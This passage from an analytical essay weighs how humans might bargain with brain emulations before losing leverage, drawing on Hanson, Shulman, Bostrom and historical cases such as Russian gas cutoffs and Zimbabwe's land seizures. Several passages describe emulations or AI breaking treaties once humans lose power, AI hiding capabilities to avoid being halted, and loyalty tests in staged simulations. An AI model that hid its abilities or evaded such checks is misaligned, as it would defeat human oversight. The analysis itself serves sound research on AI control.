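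Such a group would have less reason to leave humans alone. Its members would not save for retirement, so they would not need a rule that protected the retired. They would also be hard to deter. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of their own population to retaliation. That prospect would horrify ordinary people, but a superorganism would see the losses as like any other round of deletions, as long as it could replace the lost hardware.

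In the early emulation era, a superorganism could not easily do so. Each member would need about 20,000 chips, and only a few companies could make more. The group might care little about a threat to kill its members, but a threat to wreck their data centers would still be serious. Superorganisms would also need cheap copies to get most of their advantages, so they would probably appear late, when humans had less leverage of any kind.

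Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. The parts of a single brain share goals more closely than the members of a family do, and a small team is more united than a nation. Copies who did different jobs would learn different things, and it might be impossible to merge what they had learned into one mind. A group that kept going back to a single version would lose much of that knowledge, and its best all-round worker might be worse at each job than a specialist in it.

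Hanson also thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. An emulation could agree before copying that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would require some willingness to accept death, but not devotion to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from thieves and kidnappers. In 1994 he had expected families of copies to vary, with some very loyal and others fighting constantly.

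Hanson's reply is convincing against the idea that one superorganism would take over the world, but less reassuring about smaller superorganisms. He accepted that workers in the same trade might all be copies of one highly trained emulation and would find it somewhat easier to cooperate. If copies of a single engineer ran most of the world's chip factories, they could be dangerous to humans or to other emulations even if they controlled nothing else.

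The same unity could make a promise more believable. Shulman suggested that a group could test copies of a member in staged situations and examine their software to learn their loyalties. It could then keep those loyalties from drifting by regularly replacing each working copy with a fresh one from the same saved state. Before signing an agreement, humans could ask to see such tests. They might tell a test copy that robots had taken over every mine and factory, and watch whether she kept paying. If she did, the group could keep restoring her for as long as the agreement lasted. In the thirtieth year, the emulation deciding whether to pay humans would still be the one who had signed, and she would remember signing as if it had happened a few weeks earlier.

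Inspectors could work in a similar way. Shulman proposed that rival superorganisms enforce treaties with joint teams of copies from every side. Each team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. The team could send only short public messages and would regularly be reset to a saved state. It could then search a country without leaking military secrets, and any member could report a violation.

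Shulman designed this for treaties among emulations. Biological humans could take part only if they had emulations they trusted to represent them, and those representatives would need chips to run on. Humans would also have to make sure nobody altered the saved copies. If emulations were running the data centers by the thirtieth year, humans would have to trust an emulation to delete the latest copy and load the saved one who had promised to pay them.

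## What happened when others cut off a vital supply or bargained as their leverage ran out?

Nobody has yet had to trust an emulation to restore a saved copy, but governments and companies have often made deals with a side that was growing stronger, or cut off something the other side badly needed. Four such cases help answer whether cutting off a supply makes the other side replace it faster, and whether terms survive after the side that secured them loses its leverage. Because the cases are few and well known, they cannot show how often either happens.

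### Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied about 40% of the gas Europe used. Russia depended on Europe too. The European Union took 60% of Russia's gas exports and provided around 70% of the revenue from them, according to IEA figures reported by the Russian news agency TASS.

Russia began holding gas back before it invaded Ukraine. Modern Power Systems reports that in mid-2021 Russia stopped selling extra gas on the open market and delivered only what its long-term contracts required. After the invasion in February 2022, Russia demanded a new method of payment, and from April it cut off some countries completely. By July, the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to Germany was running at a quarter of its capacity. Sabotage disabled it in September. The IEA estimates that Russia's pipeline exports to Europe fell by half, or 83 billion cubic meters, in 2022.

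Europe bore the cost first, as gas prices there reached more than ten times their usual level in August 2022. Russia initially gained, because higher prices more than made up for the lost sales. Its oil and gas profits rose by over a third in the first ten months of 2022, even though the state company Gazprom expected to produce a fifth less gas that year, according to Daily Sabah. After Europe had found other suppliers, Gazprom made a loss for 2023, its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

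Chip owners might also profit from a partial cutoff. If they jointly withheld a third of their chips, they could charge more for the rest until somebody built new data centers, whereas an owner who switched off every emulation would lose all the rent.

Europe quickly replaced most of its Russian gas. On March 8, 2022, the European Commission announced a plan to cut imports of Russian gas by two-thirds, or about 100 billion cubic meters, within the year. ICIS's *Domestic bottlenecks and global gas markets* (2022) lists the planned replacements as 50 billion cubic meters of extra liquefied gas, shipped in, 10 billion from other countries' pipelines, and 41 billion from renewable energy and lower demand. By autumn, gas stores were more than 90% full, according to The Insider, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe had replaced two-thirds of its Russian gas. In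 October 2026 she said that Russia's share of European gas imports had fallen from 45% to 12% since 2022, the Russian journalist Церковный reports in *Евросоюз сократит импорт российского газа до нуля к концу 2027 года*.

Russia's cutoffs probably sped up the EU's move away from Russian gas, but they did not start it. The Commission published its plan a month before Russia cut off its first customers. ICIS attributes the fall in imports in late 2022 to Russia's payment demand and the damaged pipelines, not to EU policy.

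Europe has been much slower to give up the gas that Russia kept selling. Imports of Russian gas were rising again by mid-2026, according to Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026). By early December, the EU had spent €10.2 billion on liquefied gas from the Russian Arctic (Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban*, 2026). The EU has now passed a law banning Russian gas, with final deadlines in late 2027 (Caldero's *EU Russian Gas Phase-Out 2027 Explained*). Buyers who know that a supplier is dangerous may keep buying from it for years if the supply keeps coming.

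Chips and gas turbines would be much harder for emulations to replace than Russian gas was for Europe. Europe could use gas from Qatar instead, and the ships to carry it already existed. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and the wait for a gas turbine can be five years. But most emulations could pause until new suppliers were ready, whereas Europeans had to heat their homes through the winter.

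### Advanced chips for China

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Washington was trying to slow China down and did not offer to lift the restrictions in return for concessions. Rhodium Group, a research firm, described the policy as a bet that time was on America's side, even if China sped up its efforts to replace American technology.

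The restrictions have slowed China's production of advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the finest circuits, and it cannot sell them to China. That bottleneck is unlikely to ease soon, according to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). China also has trouble making fast memory. The Chinese company CXMT was still developing an older generation of it on outdated machines, according to Geopolitical Monitor. In November 2026, new American rules also limited Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad, and Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

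American restrictions were meant to keep the Chinese company Huawei and its main manufacturer from making chips more advanced than the 10-nanometer generation. But Huawei then released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, called a legitimate breakthrough.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the ban. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese companies will have 50% of it in 2026. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for the same year, reported in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*, add up to about 86% for the four largest Chinese suppliers, so the two sources probably count different things.

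Market share exaggerates China's success, though. If a foreign company with 95% of sales has to leave, local companies end up with the whole market even if they make no more chips than before. The amount of computing power Chinese companies can get matters more, and they are still short of it.

The best evidence that the restrictions encouraged substitution is Beijing's response when Washington relaxed them. In January 2026 Washington began considering licenses for Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than it had previously allowed. By the time Huang had won permission to sell it, Beijing was steering companies toward Chinese chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story. Emulations might likewise keep paying for a second supplier long after humans had ended a cutoff, because humans could start another.

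China wanted its own chip industry long before the US restricted chip exports to it in 2022. According to CSIS, China's capacity to make older kinds of chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025. Nobody knows how far the industry would have got without the restrictions. The Cipher Brief argues that they greatly accelerated China's effort, but also quotes a defender of the restrictions who says they make AI development much more expensive for China, even with current smuggling.

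Chip export restrictions may leave China with less computing power today but a stronger chip industry in ten years. Humans who cut off emulations could face the same trade-off. A cutoff that delayed the emulations' independence by three years would be very valuable if humans used that time to reach an agreement, but might be a mistake if they did not.

The type of product may also matter. China found substitutes for American chips sooner than for ASML's lithography machines. This fits the earlier argument that humans would gain more by withholding the means to replace humans than by withholding what emulations use every day. But lithography machines are also among the hardest things to make, so the difference may have little to do with American strategy.

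China was in a far stronger position than the first emulations would be. It had over a billion people, its own chip factories and a government that could spend heavily for decades. A few dozen emulations would have none of this unless a country, possibly China, took their side. An embargo on chips for emulations would need the support of both Washington and Beijing, and American restrictions have given Beijing more reason to build a supply that Washington cannot stop. The embargo would also need different rules, because an emulation needs memory more than the processing speed that matters most for AI.

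### Mines and car factories

Governments gain power over a data center once somebody has built it. This is an example of the obsolescing bargain, a theory from the economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Vernon wanted to explain why foreign mining and oil companies got generous terms at first and much worse ones later. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains the theory and reviews later tests of it.

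The company can't move the mine, and it also loses its technical advantage over time. At first, only the company knows how to extract the ore. Once the mine is running, local engineers learn the work, and local firms appear that could take over. If the mine turns out to be very profitable, the original terms start to look like a bad deal for the country. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine.

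Governments took over many foreign mines and oil fields in the early 1970s, as the theory predicts, but some companies fared better than others. Chile nationalized the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda, in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got none. Foreign oil companies did even better in Canada, where they defeated the government's National Energy Program by moving their drilling rigs out of the country, canceling new investments and getting help from the US government.

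The theory has held up less well outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, found that where technology keeps changing, foreign companies lose power very slowly and may even gain it. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered the country, because the companies wanted to sell cars there. They became harder to pressure once they had suppliers and dealers all over Mexico.

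Evidence from India gives some support to Vernon. Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed American and European manufacturers there for fifteen years after India passed restrictive laws, and found that their bargains weakened over time. Companies with more advanced technology kept more of their ownership. Eden and colleagues conclude from the whole literature that such bargains have seldom broken down in practice. However, several of these studies measure success by how much of the business the foreign company still owns, and a company can keep all its shares but still lose most of its profits to tax.

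Humans would be in the position of the mining company. They would build the data centers and chip factories, and emulations would learn to run them. The later studies suggest that humans could keep their leverage longer if they always had something new to offer, such as a better chip every two years. A carmaker can do this because it keeps its best engineers at headquarters, where the host country cannot easily learn what they know. Humans would lose this advantage if some of their chip engineers became emulations, or if AI designed the new chips.

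Early emulations would also lack the power, which Chile had from the start, to send police to occupy a mine. They could take over a data center only if they controlled its doors and power supply, or if a human government took it over for them. Humans might therefore keep what they had built for longer than Anaconda did, until emulations or the AI they worked with had enough robots to seize it.

### Reserved seats and farmland in Zimbabwe

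The white minority in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, negotiated while it still had an army but could see that it would soon lose power. Its government had fought a long war against black nationalist guerrillas. In late 1979, Britain brought the parties to Lancaster House in London to agree on a constitution that would end white rule.

White Rhodesians also had economic leverage. About 6,000 white farmers owned 45% of the agricultural land, according to Kriger's *Liberation from Constitutional Constraints* (2007). Commercial farmers produced 90% of the food that reached the market and employed more than a quarter of the workers with formal jobs.

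Under the terms in *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), white, mixed-race and Asian voters would together elect 20 of the 100 members of the lower house. The government could force a farmer to sell underused land for resettlement, or other land for certain public purposes, but it had to pay adequate compensation promptly, and the farmer could take the money abroad. For a fixed period, only a unanimous vote of the lower house could change these terms. After that, a change would need 70 votes in the lower house and two-thirds of the upper house, though the upper house could only delay it.

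| Protection | Unanimity needed until | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 reserved seats | 1987 | The government abolished them the same year |
| Compensation for land | 1990 | Parliament weakened it the same year, but mass seizures began only in 2000 |

In June 1987, about two months after the seven years required by the agreement ended, the government announced that it would abolish the seats, and it did so later that year. By then the seats gave white Zimbabweans little influence over the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe Moves to Limit Whites' Role* quotes Ian Smith, the former prime minister who had led white Rhodesia, as saying, "We could never influence government." Many white Zimbabweans told the newspaper that they would be happy to see the seats go.

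As long as the seats existed, though, a single white member could block any change to the protection for land. After 1987 the ruling party had nearly every seat in parliament, yet it waited until the protection expired in 1990. In this case, the terms outlasted much of the power that had secured them. But the farmers still fed the country, and Britain, which paid half the cost of resettlement, insisted that the government buy land only from willing sellers at full market price, according to Human Rights Watch.

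Little changed on the farms when the ten years ended. Parliament replaced "adequate" compensation with "fair" compensation and gave the government more time to pay. But the government acquired only 0.8 million hectares over the next eight years, compared with 2.7 million in the first decade, when the protection was at its strongest. Most farmers who challenged a seizure in court won. The constitution had probably never been the main obstacle, since the government bought fewer than a third of the 1,800 farms that owners offered it between 1985 and 1992.

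The mass seizures followed President Robert Mugabe's defeat in a February 2000 referendum on a new constitution, when a strong new opposition party was preparing for elections in June. Within days, veterans of the guerrilla war began occupying white farms with help from the army and police. In April, parliament declared that Britain would have to pay for any land taken, and that Zimbabwe owed farmers only for buildings and other improvements. The Supreme Court ruled the occupations illegal in November, but the government ignored the ruling and in 2005 barred farmers from challenging seizures in court. By 2007, only about 500 white commercial farmers were left.

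Zimbabwe's land seizures led to a severe economic decline, but they gave the ruling party land to hand out to its supporters just when it needed their backing. The risk of damaging their own economy might likewise not stop emulations from robbing humans, if those who decided to do it took most of the gains and left the losses to everyone else.

The farmers got a new promise in 2020, when the government agreed to pay $3.5 billion for improvements, half of it in cash that year. Africa Confidential reports that the money did not come that year. The first payment came in April 2025, when the former owners of 378 farms received $3.1 million, or 1% of what the government owed them, according to the Taipei Times (2025). They would get the rest in bonds paying 2% interest. The government set aside another $10 million for 2026, according to Shambare, in *Compensation for former commercial farmers*.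 At that rate, paying the full $3.5 billion in cash would take 350 years.

Foreign owners whose countries had signed investment treaties with Zimbabwe are getting better terms. The government seized many of their farms too, but Kadzere reports that it has promised to pay them for the land as well as the improvements. Bloomberg (2026) reported in May that the government was also returning 67 foreign-owned farms. Zimbabwe wants to borrow on world markets again, which gives foreign creditors and governments some leverage that the farmers no longer have. The treaties did not prevent the seizures, but they made the owners' claims worth more 25 years later.

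Zimbabwe differs from a future with emulations in ways that could make things better or worse for humans. Colonial governments had taken the land by force, and many black Zimbabweans saw the compensation clause as a way of making them pay for what was already theirs. Emulations would have no such grievance about most human property, unless humans had enslaved the first emulations. But humans who lost a dispute with emulations would have nowhere else to go, whereas white Zimbabweans who disliked the new government could move to Britain or South Africa. By 1987, more than 80,000 white Zimbabweans had left the country or died.

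Fixed terms would also feel longer to emulations that run faster than humans. Zimbabwe's government kept the land clause for ten years, and most of the politicians who had accepted it were still in office at the end. An emulation running at five times human speed would have to keep the same promise for 50 subjective years, and one running at a thousand times human speed for 10,000.

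## What terms could humans ask for, and when would they have to ask?

At Lancaster House, white Rhodesians asked for compensation and seats in parliament. Humans bargaining with emulations could also ask for terms such as shares in companies, a supply of electricity and a say in whose brain gets scanned. The hardest thing to arrange would be a way to enforce the terms once emulations no longer needed human help.

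| Settlement | Humans get | Emulations get | Who enforces it | After emulations stop needing humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on copies | Part of emulations' income | Permission to copy | Tax authorities | Ends if emulations control the government and want it gone |
| Ownership of firms and loans | Dividends and interest | Money for hardware | Courts and other lenders | Lasts if courts and lenders treat all owners alike |
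| Full rights under one legal system | Protection for what they own | Freedom, property and contracts | Courts and police that both sides use | Lasts unless emulations exclude humans from the law |
| Reserved land, energy and food | Enough to live on | The rest | Police and border guards | Lasts while emulations have little use for the reserve |
| Vetoes over plants, or independence in stages | Time, and a payment for each stage | An agreed path to independence | People at the plants | The vetoes end, but humans may keep the payments |
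| Choosing whom to scan | Emulations who are likely to keep promises | Life on terms they accepted beforehand | Conscience, and pressure from other copies | Lasts while the emulations' values do |

### Taxes and welfare

In a 1994 essay, Hanson preferred taxing uploads and their copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. He expected the tax to slow the growth of total wealth, but still leave it growing faster than it would without uploads. Governments could therefore compensate the losers if they could identify them. Hanson warned that political systems have often failed to find such bargains.

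Emulations might not bear the whole tax. Suppose competition has pushed an emulation's wage down to its running costs of 100. A 20% wage tax would leave it with 80, too little to cover those costs, so the wage would have to rise to 125. Employers would pay the extra 25 and hire fewer copies. Humans would own many of these employers, so humans would pay part of the tax themselves.

The tax could also look unfair. Hanson observed in a footnote that it would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. If a lawyer had a million copies, each with $1,000 a year to spare, together they would have $1 billion a year to spare and be an obvious target. But a 20% tax would take $200 from each copy, and the money might go to a retired teacher who lives on $40,000 a year. That apparent unfairness adds weight to Hanson's warning that heavy taxes could provoke a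 revolt.

If humans joined the same welfare system as emulations, it might transfer money from humans to emulations. In the scenario Hanson describes in *Em Redistribution*, a typical emulation would be poorer in financial terms than the poorest human. The money would go from the descendants of less successful people to copies of the most successful, because only the most productive minds would have huge families of poor copies.

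Suppose a fund pays 8 billion humans $10,000 a year each, and 792 billion emulations join on equal terms. Everyone then gets $100 a year. In Alexander's example, that pays for a year of life for an emulation running at human speed, but a human could not live on it for long. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also considers dividing the money according to how much good it does. This would favor emulations too, since the same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

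Hanson suggests that a welfare system could take emulations' lower living costs into account, but might then encourage or even require people who want aid to become emulations. The retired teacher, for example, might have to undergo a brain scan and become an emulation to receive a pension.

In the early emulation era, these results would be reversed. An emulation that costs $350 million a year to run would use up the stipends of 35,000 people. It would also earn far less than it cost, so a tax on its profits would raise nothing. A government could still pass the tax before there were many emulations to vote against it.

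A shared welfare system would need limits on copying. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that anyone who makes a copy might first have to post a bond large enough to support it, or obtain one of a fixed number of permits. A pension for biological humans alone would be simpler. But emulations would not be very different from human minds, so the paper rejects the easiest justification for favoring humans, which is that digital minds are very different from ours.

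### Owning shares and loans

Humans could get much of the same money without a tax if they owned the companies that employed emulations and the loans that paid for copies. Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 in wages and $5,000 from an index fund. If she loses her job, her income from the fund has to rise 11-fold to replace the full $55,000. If the fund kept pace with the economy, the economy would have to double about three and a half times. Someone with no investments would get nothing from that growth.

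*Superintelligence 18*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes his description of a future where most humans are idle and very poor, living on small savings or state support. It argues that this is not especially likely, because people with some capital would do quite well as long as nobody stole it or maneuvered them out of it. This argument does not apply to people who start with no capital.

Humans could buy some terms cheaply in advance. Overcoming Bias' *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* describes a scheme by Hanson that splits each share of a broad index fund into two claims. One pays only if a disaster for workers happens by a set date, and the other pays only if it does not. The disaster could be, for example, the share of people in the labor force falling from over 35% to under 10% in less than ten years. Together the two claims are worth exactly one share, so splitting a share carries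 no risk.

If the first claim sold for a tenth of the share price, a worker with $1,000 could buy protection equal to $10,000 of today's shares. She would need to buy early, because the price would rise as the event became more likely. AI might also trigger the payout long before anyone scanned a human brain. She would then have ordinary shares, which she could keep until emulations arrived if she could afford to.

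Lending to emulations would be unprofitable at first, because the first emulations would earn too little to pay for their hardware, let alone the interest. The loans could become a large source of income once hardware was cheap. In 1994 Hanson proposed that lenders refuse anyone whose copy family included a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the family as a whole.

Enforcement of debts could outlast human leverage, because emulations who lent money would also want to be repaid. Borrowers might still try to default only on humans. Humans could make that harder by investing through funds that also had many emulation shareholders, so that anyone who cheated the fund would cheat both. Hanson's *The Age of Em* similarly recommends mixing human and emulation institutions.

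### A share of output or a fixed guarantee

Dividends and percentage taxes give humans a share of output. A treaty could instead guarantee a fixed amount, and the gap between the two soon becomes very large if the economy grows quickly. Suppose output starts at 100 a year, and humans choose between 20% of it and a guaranteed 25 a year, which was their income before emulations existed.

| Doublings | Output | A 20% share | The guarantee | Guarantee as a fraction of output |
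|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| 3 | 800 | 160 | 25 | 3% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 20,480 | 25 | 0.02% |

Ten doublings would take ten years at one a year, or ten months at one a month. After that much growth, a 20% share of output would be worth far more to humans than a guaranteed 25 a year if emulations kept paying it, but emulations would also have more reason to stop. If humans could still do damage worth 30 a year, emulations would lose by withholding the guaranteed payment. They would gain by withholding the 20% share once output passed 150, because the share would then exceed 30.

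The guarantee is also safer than a share if the penalty for breaking a treaty grows with the economy. Suppose breaking a treaty would make emulations distrust one another and cost them 5% of output. They would then gain by withholding a 20% share at any level of output, but would no longer gain by withholding the guarantee once output passed 500.

A guarantee in money could still leave humans hungry. If they spend 5 of their guaranteed 25 on land and electricity, and those prices double whenever the economy does, the same land and electricity will cost 40 after three doublings, more than the whole payment. The treaty would have to promise actual goods or adjust the payment for prices. Choosing what to measure would be difficult. In Mohseni's model, an AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human well-being protects humans less than its apparent degree of care suggests. Emulations might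 meet a target for "living standards" with cheap virtual entertainment while fresh food became a luxury.

Humans could ask for a guaranteed payment plus a small share of output. A payment of 25 plus 1% of output would come to 1,049 after ten doublings and cost emulations about 1% of what they produced. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that even 0.01% of all resources could give humans most of what they would want, given the astronomical wealth that digital minds could create. But a 0.01% share would be a disaster for humans until output reached 250,000, after more than eleven doublings, because it would pay them less than their old income of 25.

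Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that everyone should at least get a fantastically good life. They also see a plausible but weaker case for letting existing humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10%, of all accessible resources. They offer this as a standard of fairness, not a prediction of what humans could get by bargaining.

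### One legal system for both

Humans would own the hardware, energy and territory only while someone enforced their claims. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, humans and AI systems would probably be trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side did, each would do better by permanently disabling or destroying it, although the conflict would badly harm both. To escape this, they propose giving AI systems property and contract rights, and the right to sue those who wrong them.

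Humans could offer emulations the same rights as humans if the emulations agreed to use the same law among themselves. Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values*, on Overcoming Bias, compares this to choosing a country to retire in, where a retiree with no skills to sell cares mainly that people respect her property. Emulations would find it harder to abolish a law that also protected them than a special statute that protected only humans.

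Some humans would lose a lot under this settlement. When Filan asked Assadi what humans would still own if AI systems had property rights, Assadi said basically anything, including land, computing companies and data companies, except the AI systems themselves. A company that owned a brilliant engineer's emulation would likewise lose her, and would fight the change. Legislators would face less opposition if they banned such ownership before anyone had bought an emulation.

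Rights might also let emulations legally acquire nearly everything. A reader raised this worry about AI in the discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something, with a mention of cost disease, the tendency of work that is hard to automate to become relatively more expensive. Emulations might pay well for meals cooked by biological humans, but legal rights could not guarantee that demand.

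Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law would also have to be far more stable than any in history, because of the same problem with speed that worried Caplan. At one upheaval per subjective century, a human who lived for 80 years would see four upheavals if emulations ran at five times human speed, and 800 if they ran at a thousand times.

### Land, electricity and food

A reserve would stop emulations from outbidding humans for what humans need to stay alive. Mohseni notes that technology reduces the land, food and energy a person needs only up to a point, so growth alone might not make human needs small enough to ignore.

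The world generates roughly 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 3.5 terawatts. If humans reserved all of it for themselves, they would deny emulations enough power to run about 135,000 of them at 26 megawatts each. Early emulations would lose almost nothing by agreeing, because there would not be enough chips to run that many. But at Hanson's 16 watts each, the same electricity could run 220 billion. Emulations could then be very tempted to break the agreement, unless they had built plenty of power stations of their own.

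Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* describes a discouraging precedent from American history. Thomas Jefferson hoped that Native Americans would adopt modern farming, need much less land and give up the rest without being harmed. The plan worked well for the Cherokee, among others, but Andrew Jackson's government still took land that treaties had guaranteed them and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi blames both racist ideology and the government's lack of police to keep white settlers out. Even a well-meaning emulation government might struggle to keep its own citizens off human land.

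Assadi argues that the removal also hurt the United States, because other tribes found it harder to trust American offers and the wars with them became worse. The risk of such harm did not protect the Cherokee, and it would protect humans even less if emulations had no other groups left to negotiate with.

Humans might ask to keep Earth and leave space to emulations. Bostrom and Shulman warn that the vast majority of resources, even within the Solar System, lie beyond Earth, and that a society with access to them could quickly dwarf one without. Humans who accepted this division would keep their farms but have no hope of resisting the emulations, although the emulations would have much less need for the farms.

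### Vetoes and stages

Humans could also insist on controlling a few facilities that emulations could not quickly replace. A treaty might let a chip factory run only if a human panel renewed its license every month. A chip factory would suit this better than a power station because it takes longer to duplicate and is harder to hide. The panel's members would need protection from bribes and threats, and other humans would need some way to remove them if they bargained only for themselves. The panel would lose its leverage once emulations had a second factory.

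Humans could sell independence to emulations gradually. In the earlier example, humans and emulations produce 100 a year together, and humans could produce 10 alone. If they split the gains from working together equally, each increase of 0.05 in emulations' independence permanently lowers human income by 2.5 a year, a loss worth 25 today at 10% interest. Emulations that earn 60 a year could pay 25 in advance and still have 35. An increase of 0.1 would cost 50 and leave them only 10 to live on, so they would have to borrow or ask humans to trust them to pay later.

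Eleven small steps would take independence from 0.3 to 0.85, and humans would collect 275. Invested at 10% interest, that would earn 27.5 a year. Together with the 12.5 a year they could still bargain for, humans would have the 40 they started with. Emulations would agree only if the robots also raised total output, since otherwise the emulations would pay exactly what each step was worth to them and gain nothing.

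Emulations would pay humans before each step, so nobody would have to trust a promise about the distant future. But humans would end up with money instead of vetoes, and would then need courts to protect that money.

The two sides would also have to agree on when a step had happened. Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone, since AI systems would then try to hide their capabilities. A treaty could instead use the number of robots and chip factories, which inspectors can see, and whether emulations had paid on time.

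Some humans might want to keep the veto whatever they were offered. In another of Mohseni's results, humans who value being able to correct an AI are better off than before only if the AI cares enough to accept correction. People who similarly valued being able to correct emulations would consider the fund of 275 poor compensation.

### Choosing the first people

Terms are easiest to impose if a volunteer accepts them before the scan. Hanson thought copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job, so the choice of those people could matter enormously. A developer could look for volunteers who have strong ties to other humans and a record of keeping promises even when doing so was against their interests, and ask each to agree that all her copies would pay 1% of their income to humans.

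An emulation who made a promise would have several reasons to keep it. Every copy of her would remember making it, and the other copies would suffer if one of them ruined their shared reputation. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so an emulation in an unusual situation would suspect a test and behave especially well. If she faced ten staged chances to cheat for every real one, and real cheating would gain her 100, a penalty of just over 10 for each failed test would deter her. The tests work only while someone who wants her to keep the promise runs them.

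But the volunteer who promises the most may be the wrong person to copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent does not reliably protect digital minds if one unusually compliant person can be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. A rival developer could also undo careful selection by scanning someone dishonest who would work for less.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a more deliberate version, in which people create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve human rights and privileges. Critics might object to engineering someone's loyalties before birth. The paper answers that programmers have to give an AI some preferences anyway, and that a designed mind need not have deeper desires that conflict with them. Neither answer works well for emulations, which start with a real person's preferences and could feel torn if someone altered them. Choosing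 among willing volunteers avoids much of this objection because it doesn't alter their minds.

### When to sign

Humans would gain the most from an agreement made while they could still stop emulations from becoming independent. In the earlier example, robots raise output from 100 to 300 a year. If humans can block the robots by withholding motors, then without a deal humans get 40 and emulations get 60. A deal adds 200, and splitting that equally gives humans 140 in total. If humans wait to negotiate until the robots exist, they get 12.5.

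Emulations would lose nothing at first by promising 140, because the payments would start only when the robots started. Twenty emulations would mostly be giving away the income of copies that did not yet exist. But humans would need a way to hold those copies to the promise, so Mohseni recommends building commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition. Any later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power, and would also have to bind a party that might eventually outthink its enforcers.

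One candidate is what Bostrom and Shulman call a treaty bot, an AI that both sides trust to enforce an agreement. For many purposes it would need at least human-level abilities. The parties could build it together, but this fails if one can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less skilled party could build it, if able to make one that is good enough, and the more skilled party could inspect it.

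Both methods would work best early. Emulations running at five times human speed might not be much better engineers than the humans they negotiate with, whereas later ones could spend centuries of subjective time looking for a flaw. Humans would also have to keep control of the bot's hardware or trust the bot to defend it.

Before the first scan, humans could pass laws, buy shares and choose volunteers, but they would have no emulation to negotiate with. A volunteer could sign a contract herself, but a court might decide that it ended when the scan killed her. Legislators would first need to settle whether such a contract binds her emulation.

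Binding her copies is easier to justify. Bostrom and Shulman compare related copies to earlier and later stages of one person's life, and suggest that the copies might share rights and responsibilities. Hanson thought large copy families would have obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures, so a family could also send someone to renegotiate the treaty. Neither idea covers people scanned later. Lenders and chip owners could require them to accept the treaty before getting hardware, but a country outside the treaty could offer hardware without that condition.

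If humans waited to negotiate until there was a large and representative population of emulations, the agreement would be more legitimate, but humans would get worse terms. Suppose the two sides renewed an equal split every year, and emulations' independence rose by 0.05 a year from 0.3, where 1 is full independence. Humans would fall below their old income of 25 after six years, eight years before emulations became fully independent. If AI ran the factories before anyone scanned a brain, humans might have nothing left to withhold by the time an emulation could sign an agreement.

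Signing early also means deciding when people know least. Bostrom and Shulman want institutions that can regulate dangerous AI technology to be set up early, but advise against making too many specific permanent choices before people have had time to reflect. Humans could follow both recommendations by making only a few terms permanent, such as a guaranteed supply of food and electricity and a ban on owning emulations. They could leave taxes, voting and the size of any share for later negotiations, though they would have less leverage by then.

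### Would hard bargaining make enemies?

Humans who bargained hard might create the hostility they wanted to guard against. Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that rights would give AI systems less reason to deceive people and would replace constant conflict and control with trust. Assadi adds that denying them rights would make "AIs against humans" the natural way to divide the world, and gives slave revolts as examples. Rebels in Rome's Third Servile War crucified captured citizens, and in 1804 Haiti's new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

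Humans might be harsh without having thought much about it. In 2009, Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they wanted, and most preferred weak ones that were easy to kill. When he then asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges.

Mohseni's advice, by contrast, includes preserving humans' ability to harm AI's interests after AI no longer needs people. An emulation could easily see this as a standing threat against her. But if humans gave up all leverage and relied on gratitude, they would have no protection once emulations' feelings changed. The danger of hard bargaining depends partly on what humans threaten to do. Unlike threatening to delete someone, refusing to sell motors until both sides have agreed on terms is ordinary commerce, and emulations who had once been engineers or union members would recognize it.

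If humans enforced the treaty by restoring the saved copy who signed it, they would also restore any grievance she had about signing. A copy who had signed to save her life would wake up each time with a fresh memory of the threat.

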